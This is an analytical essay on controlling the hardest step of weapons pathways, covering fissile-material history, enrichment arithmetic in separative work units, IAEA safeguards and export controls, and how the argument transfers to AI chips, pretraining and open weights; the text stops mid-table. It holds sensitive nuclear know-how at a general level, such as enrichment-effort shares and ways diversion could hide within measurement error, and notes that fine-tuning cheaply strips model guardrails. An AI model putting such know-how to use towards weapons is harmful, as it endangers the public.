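# Chokepoint logic in weapons control: from fissile material to AI pretraining

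## The argument for controlling the hardest step, and the terms it needs

In weapons control, a chokepoint is a step that every practical route to a weapon must pass through and that few actors can perform or replace. The best-known example is making fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. International nuclear controls concentrate on this material because making it is the hardest step towards a bomb. Researchers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. In several of them, researchers look for chokepoints in AI development, mainly in the supply of advanced computer chips.

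Controlling the hardest step is a way to choose what to watch when an authority cannot watch every step of a weapons pathway. A weapons pathway is the set of steps, some of them alternatives, that lead from available inputs to a usable weapon. In 1977 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment sorted the routes to a nuclear weapon into covert diversion of material, open diversion, plants built for the purpose, and purchase or theft, and it matched each route with the controls that suited it best. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the accounting and inspections (called safeguards) that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use, now does something similar state by state. According to the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the agency works out the "acquisition paths" open to a state and uses them to concentrate its effort where it matters most. By the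 glossary's definition, an acquisition path ends when the state has enough suitable nuclear material in metal form, not when it has a finished weapon, so the definition already includes a choice of which steps to watch.

### Uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Reactor operators and bomb-makers both want uranium-235, which makes up only 0.711% of it, according to a glossary from DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry. Enrichment raises that share. Low-enriched uranium contains more uranium-235 than natural uranium but less than 20%, and most power reactors run on it. *High-enriched uranium*, a definition published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets the threshold for highly enriched uranium at 20%. Weapons programmes want uranium enriched well above that level, which is called "weapons-grade".

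Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel. A state that wants a bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not both.

Analysts measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). They also estimate a state's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb with its existing material and facilities.

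### The premises

Write X for the thing to control, and the argument runs like this:

1. The weapon needs an input, X.
2. X has no practical substitute.
3. Few actors can make X.
4. Outsiders can notice when someone makes X or moves it.
5. The remaining steps are too easy or too hidden to police.
6. So an authority that cannot watch every step should control X.

The first three premises are about the world. Whether a bomb needs fissile material, whether a substitute would work, and how many states can produce the material are questions of physics and industry, and the answers don't depend on whether a regulator exists. The next two premises are about the regulator's means. What outsiders can detect depends on their instruments, intelligence and rights of access, so a new inspection agreement can immediately change what they can detect, even if the weapon stays the same.

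A control on X achieves little if the weapon-maker can switch to Y, so the argument depends heavily on the absence of substitutes. No single nuclear material strictly meets this condition. Plutonium can replace highly enriched uranium, and Acton notes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that the United States has tested warheads containing a third material, uranium-233. The IAEA deals with this by defining X broadly enough to include the substitutes, and its rules cover uranium-233 along with the other two. In 1999 its board also considered neptunium and americium. It judged the risk from neptunium considerably lower than from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium practically nil, but arranged to monitor both. The agency uses part of that monitoring to confirm that separated stocks remain too small to matter, and therefore that premise 2 still holds. A similar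 check seems sensible for any regime built on this argument.

In the mid-2010s, Acton counted fifteen states that operated enrichment plants, reprocessing plants or both. About 110 had some capability to make the dual-use, non-nuclear components that go into nuclear facilities. ("Dual-use" means useful for both civilian and military purposes or, in export control, for both nuclear and non-nuclear ones.) A regime that policed only components would have to cover about seven times as many states.

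There are few makers partly because of the controls themselves. Urenco, a British-Dutch-German enrichment consortium, supplied centrifuges for plants in the United States and France on terms that kept the classified design details from the operators. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea built their enrichment plants with technology that came illicitly from Urenco. So premise 3 holds partly because of policy, and theft makes it less true.

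New technology can also weaken a chokepoint. Acton gives the example of Silex, a laser enrichment process to which General Electric acquired the rights in 2006. Its developer advertised that a Silex plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant, which might also make a secret plant harder to find. That would weaken premise 4, and a profitable plant might encourage other states to try lasers, which would weaken premise 3. The US regulator licensed a commercial facility in 2012 without considering these risks, on the ground that its role in nonproliferation was limited to the handling of classified information. The company did write an assessment, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

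Premise 5 is the hardest to pin down because "too easy" and "too hidden" are different complaints. An easy step is one that many actors can perform, whereas a hidden step may be difficult and still leave nothing for an inspector to find. The nearest official statement of the premise is in the IAEA glossary, which explains that the agency's inspection criteria assume that any state, whatever its circumstances, may already be able to convert diverted material into a form fit for a weapon. The agency's time estimates also assume that the necessary plants exist and that the non-nuclear parts of the device are built and tested. These assumptions are cautious planning rules, not evidence that the last steps are easy, but they show why an inspectorate would rather not depend on catching anyone at those steps.

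The full argument is often shortened. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reasons that because acquiring the nuclear material is the most difficult part of making a bomb, states should guard all weapon-usable material as if it were a weapon. This is sound advice on nuclear security, but "control the hardest step" is incomplete as a general rule. Difficulty helps the regulator by keeping the number of makers small, but a very difficult step is a poor thing to control if there is an easy way around it. Even when all five premises hold, the conclusion also requires a judgement that the protection justifies the burden on people who want X for ordinary reasons.

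### Upstream and downstream control

That cost depends on where the control falls along the pathway. Upstream control, such as a limit on the sale of enrichment equipment, applies to inputs or early steps, before anyone has settled what the product is for. Downstream control applies to modification, deployment or use once a general-purpose product exists. An example is a law against using an AI system for some military purpose.

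Most regulation is downstream. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe that rules in most sectors restrict harmful products or make manufacturers liable for the damage, and that policymakers have often preferred penalties after the event. They argue for regulating upstream when a disaster would be so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards, because the threat of penalties is then not much use and prevention has to start earlier. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers certain chemicals and their precursors as well as finished weapons.

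Upstream control affects civilian as well as military users because they share the early steps. A centrifuge raises the proportion of uranium-235 whether the customer runs a power station or a weapons programme. The two uses differ later, in the level of enrichment and what happens to the product. Acton describes nuclear technology as a military technology that also has peaceful uses, since the wartime bomb project enriched uranium and separated plutonium before anyone did either for electricity.

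Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, hold that enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose, so a hard line separates civilian from military nuclear programmes. They argue that AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help someone make a poison. They are right about the contrast but overstate the nuclear side of it. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium both have some civilian use as reactor fuel, as Acton notes, and France, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom have all chosen to reprocess spent fuel from their power programmes. Nuclear regulators do have a measurable sign of military purpose, because instruments can distinguish uranium enriched to 4% from uranium enriched to 90%, and very few civilian customers need the second.

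An "upstream" control can start partway along the pathway instead of at the first step. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing, and the full procedures begin once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. States that have accepted an additional protocol must also report on their mines, but full accounting still begins at the later stage.

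### Chips, pretraining and weights

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, which are large webs of simple processing units. A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units connect. For practical purposes, having the weights means having the model, since anyone who has them can run and modify it.

Developers produce the weights by training, which takes compute. Compute is the processing done by AI chips, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns general abilities from a very large dataset. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as weeks or months of work for tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, from which developers make more specialised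 versions.

All training after that is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour or teach it a field. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Distillation is a kind of short cut in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it part of the stronger model's ability.

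Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. Across all users, it takes most of the world's AI compute, but Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips. A military unit running one copy may therefore not need the data centre that a company needs to serve millions of people.

When developers release a model, they can either keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send it queries, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model.

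Pretraining is comparable to enrichment mainly because it is expensive. Few organisations can afford to develop a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to Bengio and colleagues. They also report, however, that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

### What has to be settled for AI

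Some of the premises look strong for computing hardware. Sastry and colleagues argue that large concentrations of AI chips are detectable, that an owner can exclude others from using them, that regulators can count them, and that very few firms make them. Chips may even be the easier case on that last point. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. These premises concern who can make X and whether anyone will notice, so they leave open whether the weapon needs X at all.

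*The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises policy for moving from the claim that compute is a bottleneck for frontier research to the claim that compute is a proxy for the risk of weaponisation. Anyone building a nuclear bomb needs fissile material, but a weapon that uses AI needs only a model good enough for its task, which may be far less capable than the best model in the world. Sastry and colleagues concede that specialised military AI may use too little compute for compute controls to reach it. It is therefore unclear whether large-scale pretraining is the hardest step towards AI for use in weapons or only towards the most capable general models.

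Copying a trained model takes only storage, whereas every additional bomb needs more fissile material. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, which lets a person with moderate expertise skip the compute that training required. Klyman and Piliero think that very little can stop a model's spread once its developer has released it openly, and they add that fine-tuning cheaply removes its guardrails. A control on pretraining could therefore work perfectly until a model's release and do nothing about that model afterwards. This leaves open what can still be controlled, and who could control it, once trained weights exist and others can adapt them at low cost.

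## Why fissile material is the hardest part of a nuclear weapon

The case for controlling fissile material goes back to January 1946, when a US government committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants to work out how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the federal power agency the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. Its physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and the other three were executives at New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, presented their unanimous conclusion that a treaty against the bomb would give no security if it relied on inspection alone.

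### The proposal of 1946

The consultants started from the common proposal at the time, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban, but they gave it up. Peaceful and military work on atomic energy follow the same course for much of the way, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to determine how the owner meant to use the product. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single gaseous diffusion plant, a type used to enrich uranium during the war. Those inspectors would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments, and the consultants doubted that qualified people would want the job.

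Technical change was a deeper worry. Inspectors who only inspect fall behind the engineers they watch, and they can't search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Rivalry between states made all of this worse, since a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to start cheating too.

The consultants were more hopeful because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and they saw no sign that this would change. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only by someone who already has a fair amount of uranium. They wrote that protection against the misuse of atomic energy would be vastly more difficult if it could come from clay or iron. Their reasoning relied on the premise that the key input has no practical substitute, and the physics behind that premise was already firm in 1946.

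The consultants then divided the field into dangerous and safe activities. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems, or could do so after small alterations: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning that material into weapons. Their list of dangerous activities had four entries:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
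- enriching uranium
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research and development on atomic explosives

Medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers was clearly safe, and so were small research reactors. Power reactors could also count as safe, with some supervision, if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which was uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with a substance that made it unfit for a bomb until the substance was removed. The consultants guessed that a state that seized the fuel of one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. They admitted that new methods might one day make denatured material usable in a bomb without being purified first, and they warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed".

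*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. The Authority would run the mines and refineries, and build and operate every enrichment plant and every reactor that produced plutonium in quantity. States and companies could do the safe work under licence, using denatured material that the Authority still owned. This work would depend on the dangerous operations for its fuel, and the report projected that about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants.

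International ownership would make detection much simpler. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is illegal, and nobody has to prove what its owner wants the ore for. The consultants thought it far easier to find an operation that should not exist than to show that a lawful one was being misused. They also believed that the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large to hide. They based this belief on the plants of their day, and the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used a great deal of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be so, but added that it was "not a law of nature".

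The Acheson-Lilienthal Report said that every stage from raw material to weapon needed some sort of control, because control at any single point was not reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Its list of dangerous activities included mining and weapons research as well as enrichment plants. But it described the plants that produce fissile material as perhaps the most dangerous operations of all. It also expressed the hope that once the proposed Atomic Development Authority controlled both the raw materials and the fissile products, it would need no elaborate inspection of anything else.

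Acheson's committee also made a rough estimate of how much time shared knowledge would save a bomb program. In its covering letter, it considered a country that had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build atomic weapons within five years. The committee thought that country might save as much as a year if the United States disclosed the technical information other governments needed to judge the plan. The remaining four years of work would still have to be done. The officials who made this estimate wanted to reassure Congress and the public, and governments never created the Authority that would have tested the rest of the plan. But the committee included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and knew what it had required.

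### What the Manhattan Project spent its money on

The Manhattan Project had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. The figures below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

| Site or item | Spending to end of 1945 ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
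| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together received 84% of the Manhattan Project's money, about 21 times as much as Los Alamos, the design laboratory. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein puts the share spent on making fissile material at about 80%. The exact share depends on what one counts, but it is far larger than Los Alamos's either way. Excluding Oak Ridge's headquarters, utilities and laboratory leaves 74% for its three enrichment plants and Hanford. Adding the "special operating materials", which Wellerstein says were mostly uranium, raises that to 79%.

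The comparison still somewhat exaggerates the cost of material relative to design, because the United States was in a hurry and paid for several routes at once. It built three kinds of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge and a plutonium complex at Hanford, although one successful route would have been enough for a bomb and a later programme could choose just one. But Hanford alone cost more than five times as much as Los Alamos, which was designing weapons for both materials, so a programme that copied only the plutonium route would still have spent most of its money on material.

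Wellerstein reports that 73% of the total went on building plant and the rest on operations. At Hanford, the share for plant was 87%. The United States was buying a production system that could go on making bombs, so the totals are a poor guide to the cost of one extra weapon. They reflect the cost of setting up production, which is the relevant cost for a state that has no bomb and is deciding whether to try for one.

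Money is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a laboratory could cost far less than a factory and still be impossible to staff. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone. The German wartime programme is better evidence than the budget. Wellerstein judges that German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, though they were wrong about several things, but that Germany was nowhere near a bomb because it never moved from the laboratory to industrial production. This is a single case, and a country losing a war has many reasons to fail at large projects, but it does show that a country can understand much of the physics without producing a weapon.

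### What the Nth Country Experiment tested

Los Alamos had the help of some of the best physicists in the world, so we can't judge from its small budget how hard weapon design would be for anyone else. In the spring of 1964, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested this by asking two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from public sources. The project took its name from the "Nth country problem", a phrase analysts then used for the unknown next states to get the bomb.

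The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified US records, has collected the government's released records on the project. The designers could read only open literature, which by then included a great deal on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. They could also use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. Their design had to have a "militarily significant" explosive yield, so that a small country with a few such weapons would gain real influence in its foreign relations. A committee oversaw the work, but the designers could communicate with it only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions could not give them hints.

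The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took about three and, by the laboratory's count, required three person-years of effort. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at Livermore. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a draft of its final report in December 1966. It submitted the design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

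The designers chose a plutonium weapon, partly because it was the more interesting problem, although they thought they could have finished a uranium one much sooner. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that this was a natural choice for a scientist, but that the government of an Nth country might care more about quick results.

Livermore did not tell Dobson and Selden whether their design would have worked until after their last briefing. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. An announcement inside the State Department also described the design as workable. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust, because the Energy Department has removed the main conclusions from the released text. According to the Nuclear Museum, some experts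 doubt the designers' confidence, and the Eby and Germain critique is too heavily redacted to show its objections.

If the officials were right, secrecy about design is a weak barrier against a small, able team. But this team was very able. According to National Security Archive records, when Frank was asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested that they could not. Livermore was selective, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at wartime Los Alamos did not.

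The experiment covered only the design of the weapon. Nobody built any part of it, and the designers assumed that their imaginary country already had plutonium, explosives plants, workshops and testing facilities. An appendix to the report called the plutonium "the major expense" and gave a typical estimate of $60 million for a reactor and the associated processing plants. Running them would cost about $10 million a year, including salaries for several hundred people, whereas the design had required only three people.

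The experiment can't show by itself that material is harder to get than a design, because it assumed the material was available. It does rule out design as the hardest step. A country able to run a reactor and a reprocessing plant could almost certainly find three good physicists, so the lack of a blueprint would not stop it.

### The arithmetic of enrichment

Spending records and design exercises group all the work of producing fissile material together. For uranium, we can calculate how the effort is distributed across enrichment, using separative work units (SWU).

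An enrichment plant takes in uranium as feed and sends out two streams, an enriched product and a depleted waste that engineers call tails. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and waste in kilograms, and let x with the matching subscript be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium of either kind, so two balances hold:

F = P + W

x_F F = x_P P + x_W W

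Together they give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W)

The work depends on a "value function", which the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure one. Separative work is the value that leaves the plant minus the value that came in:

SWU = P V(x_P) + W V(x_W) − F V(x_F)

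Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium at 0.711%, leaving 0.3% in the tails. It needs 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218.2 kg, of feed, and 217.2 kg goes out as waste. The values are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869. The separative work is therefore 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

Now suppose that the operator stops partway, at 4%, and finishes the job later. In the later stage the tails leave at 0.711%, the natural grade, and go back to the start as ordinary feed. With that convention no separation is wasted, and the work of the two stages adds up exactly to the original 193 SWU. The same calculation for other stopping points gives this table:

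| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at that level for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of total | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218.2 kg | 0 SWU | 0% | 192.9 SWU |
| 4% | 27.1 kg | 143.2 SWU | 74% | 49.7 SWU |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177.4 SWU | 92% | 15.6 SWU |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188.8 SWU | 98% | 4.1 SWU |
| 90% | 1.0 kg | 192.9 SWU | 100% | 0 SWU |

Most of the work of enrichment comes early because that is when the plant removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 140 parts of uranium-238 for each part of uranium-235. At 4% enrichment only 24 parts remain, so the plant has already removed 116 of the 140. Going from 60% to 90% takes little additional work because very little material is left to process.

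These shares depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails. If the first stage leaves 0.2% instead of 0.3%, the natural uranium needed falls to about 176 kg, the total work rises to about 227 SWU, and the share of work done by the time the uranium reaches 4% enrichment rises to 78%. An operator can also save work on the last step by using more 60% material. Going from 60% to 90% with 20% tails takes about 2.2 SWU per kilogram of product, but uses 1.75 kg of 60% material instead of 1.5 kg. Those 2.2 SWU are about 1% of the work already done to enrich the material, the same proportion that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives for Iran's stockpile of 60% uranium.

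A regulator who waits for bomb-grade uranium to appear will therefore act only after almost all the separative work is done. Even enriching uranium to 20%, the legal threshold for highly enriched uranium, takes 92% of that work. If separative work is the obstacle that keeps states from a bomb, they overcome most of it by enriching uranium to the levels that power companies use.

Making civilian fuel also takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Someone with 27 kg of uranium enriched to 4% already has about three-quarters of the separative work for a kilogram of bomb-grade metal. They still need to convert the fuel into a form that an enrichment plant can take, enrich it further in such a plant, and build the weapon, so they are not three-quarters of the way there in time or skill. But the plant can be much smaller than one that starts from natural uranium, because it has only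 about a quarter of the work to do.

The calculation compares one part of enrichment with another, so it doesn't show whether enrichment is harder than weapon design. It also leaves out plutonium, for which the difficult installations are the reactor and the reprocessing plant. Physics and the choice of tails fix the number of SWU at 193, but the price of each SWU depends on the machine that does the separating. *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass, 1983) describes how experts after the war assumed that only the richest industrial countries could afford gaseous diffusion plants, and how newer techniques then opened the enrichment route to smaller and poorer ones. The gas centrifuge, which later reached Pakistan, Iran and North Korea, did most to overturn the assumption. The number of states that can supply the 193 SWU therefore depends on engineering, as the consultants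 of 1946 suspected when they looked at Oak Ridge.

### Skill and organisation

Critics of this argument say it overemphasizes material and neglects the role of people. Frank raised this point when he introduced the Livermore briefings. Many people after the war had believed that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. Frank granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would expect real understanding to be much harder to transfer.

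The National Security Archive connects his remark with what scholars call tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice and by working alongside those who already have it. It cites a 1995 paper by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi as the classic statement of the idea. Weapons designers rely on shared judgement, with senior colleagues reviewing the proposals of junior ones, and on practical experience with explosives and electronics that no textbook fully supplies. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, has similarly argued that having the right materials and documents does not guarantee a working weapon. The political scientist Jacques Hymans emphasises management. He argues that governments with weak institutions interfere with their scientists and so delay or ruin their own nuclear programmes.

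This objection correctly identifies a limit of the Nth Country Experiment. Its three participants produced a design on paper, which is the kind of knowledge that spreads easily, but nobody tested whether an ordinary workshop in an ordinary country could have made the parts. The claim that the steps after obtaining fissile material are easy is therefore weaker than it looks. A better argument for controlling the material is that those later steps are hard to detect.

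Much of the scarce skill in a weapons programme goes into making the fissile material, so it is less clear that skill rivals material as the hardest part. Wellerstein's list of the "really hard stuff" that official accounts of the Manhattan Project left out includes chemistry, metallurgy, engineering know-how and the construction of the great production plants. A badly managed state will have trouble at the weapons laboratory, and at least as much at an enrichment plant, where far more people and equipment must work together for years. A shortage of skill and organisation is therefore a large part of why fissile material is hard to make.

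A group that steals or buys fissile material skips the industrial work of producing it, so the only barrier left is the skill that the remaining steps demand. The tacit-knowledge objection is strongest for such a group, and it offers some comfort. Decades after helping to design a weapon from public sources, Selden thought that a terrorist group could build one if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. His opinion carries some weight because he went on to a career in weapons development at Livermore and Los Alamos. The tacit-knowledge objection is also a poor reason to guard the material less carefully, since outsiders cannot measure a hidden group's skill.

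Skill is hard to control for the same reason. The consultants of 1946 wrote that a system that relied on inspection would have to check where scientists and many technologists, probably including students, lived and worked, and they expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. A country can restrict visas and classify documents, but it cannot inventory experience as it can uranium.

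The objection therefore affects forecasts more than the choice of what to control. Separative work gives the earliest date a state with a given plant could have enough material for a bomb. The formula doesn't account for poor management, which may add years.

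## How nuclear safeguards control fissile material, and where they fail

The international authority proposed in 1946 was never created, so enrichment and reprocessing plants stayed under national control and governments relied on inspection instead. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The treaty does not forbid them to enrich uranium or separate plutonium for civilian use. Inspectors are supposed to notice missing material early enough for other governments to step in, since the inspectors have no power to stop a state from making a bomb. The IAEA hopes that the risk of early detection will deter states from trying.

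### From declaration to inspection

A state starts by declaring its nuclear material and describing each plant that holds any. The description, which the IAEA calls design information, covers the plant's layout, the amount and movement of material inside it, and the operator's bookkeeping. Under an old rule, a state could wait to provide it until about 180 days before the plant received its first material, when construction was well advanced. A newer rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the newer rule in February 2021. It is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not apply it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the agency's board.

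Inspectors check the building against the description and divide the plant into areas, so that they can measure whatever enters or leaves each one. The operator then periodically works out a balance for each area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a store of intact fuel rods, an inspector can count the rods and should find none missing. In a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas, the measured amount almost never matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The error could then be as large as 80 kg, ten times the amount that the IAEA thinks might be enough for a bomb. An operator could remove a little at a time and hope that the loss stays within the error. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion,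 as opposed to abrupt diversion, in which the operator takes the material all at once.

A stricter test would catch more thefts but also cast suspicion on more operators who had stolen nothing. According to the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA usually set the false alarm rate at 5% or less and planned its sampling around two detection probabilities, a high one of 90% and a low one of 20%. Even a 20% chance of exposure may deter a government with a lot to lose, though it would hardly worry one that has already decided to leave the treaty.

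Seals and cameras monitor material between inspections. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container, so inspectors can rely on an old measurement instead of making a new one. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record has a gap, inspectors have to find and measure everything again.

During an inspection, inspectors examine the accounting records, count and measure a sample of items, and check the seals. They may also wipe surfaces to look for traces of undeclared material. The IAEA assumes that a state that diverts material will try to hide the loss, for example by replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies or by borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. It therefore coordinates some checks across a whole country.

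These methods test whether a declaration is correct, but a state can also leave things out of it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large undeclared programme while under safeguards. The IAEA then put much more effort into checking whether declarations were complete, and in 1997 it adopted the model for the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If inspectors find no sign of diversion or hidden activity in a state that has accepted the protocol, the IAEA can formally conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and may then inspect some of its plants less often.

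### Matching detection time to conversion time

The frequency of inspection depends on two estimates. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, with an allowance for losses in manufacture. "Conversion time" is the time a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts if it had prepared everything else. The IAEA's principle is that detection time should roughly match conversion time, and this gives the following goals for states in which it has not drawn its broader conclusion:

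| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, 25 kg uranium-235 or 8 kg uranium-233 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
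| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The figures for enriched uranium refer only to its uranium-235 content. A state would need about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or about 42 kg enriched to 60%, to have 25 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity of low-enriched uranium at 4% is almost 1,900 kg. The quantities and conversion times in the 2022 glossary are unchanged from 2001.

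For metal, the IAEA's detection goal doesn't meet the agency's principle that detection time should match conversion time. A state could finish the weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, so monthly inspections might come too late. Even where the two times match, an alarm at the end of conversion gives other governments no time to respond. The IAEA's cautious assumptions about a state's preparations partly make up for this, as does the extra time needed for transport and final assembly, which conversion time doesn't include.

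### Export lists, and what the regime leaves alone

The IAEA counts material, but a state also needs equipment to make it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), made up of 48 governments, coordinates controls on exports of that equipment. Supplier states formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. Its "trigger list" covers nuclear material and equipment made specially for nuclear work, such as reactors and the main parts of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Exports of anything on this list require safeguards in the buying country. In 1992, after Iraq's secret programme was discovered, the members added a second list for dual-use goods, including some machine tools and high-strength metals. Members agree on the lists by consensus, but each government issues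 its own licences, and no treaty obliges it to follow the group's guidelines. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to have export controls and to outlaw private trafficking in weapons technology, but states with few resources struggle to enforce such laws.

This leaves much of the weapons pathway under little control. The IAEA's powers concern nuclear material, so designing a weapon on a computer or testing parts that contain no uranium or plutonium is mostly outside its oversight. The NSG's dual-use list covers some components and test equipment, but nobody inspects them as the IAEA inspects uranium. In the 2000s the IAEA questioned Iran about alleged work on detonators and a missile warhead, using documents from other governments. Iran said the documents were forged. Inspectors can settle a dispute about the weight of a uranium container by weighing it, but they have no equivalent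 check for a disputed document.

Some fissile material also falls outside safeguards. A state may withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine reactor if it notifies the IAEA and promises not to make explosives with it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular plants and supplies. The five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises choose which facilities to offer for safeguards. Safeguards are therefore strictest for states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

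### A cheaper route: the gas centrifuge

The enormous size of enrichment plants helped the early regime. Gaseous diffusion, the dominant method after World War II, separates the two kinds of uranium so slightly at each stage that a plant needs a very long chain of stages. A gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at high speed, separates far more at each stage.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
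|---|---|---|
| Separation factor of one stage | at most 1.004 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Stages needed for weapons-grade uranium | nearly 1,800 at the very least | about 30 to 40 |
| Power use per square metre | about 10,000 watts | about 160 watts |

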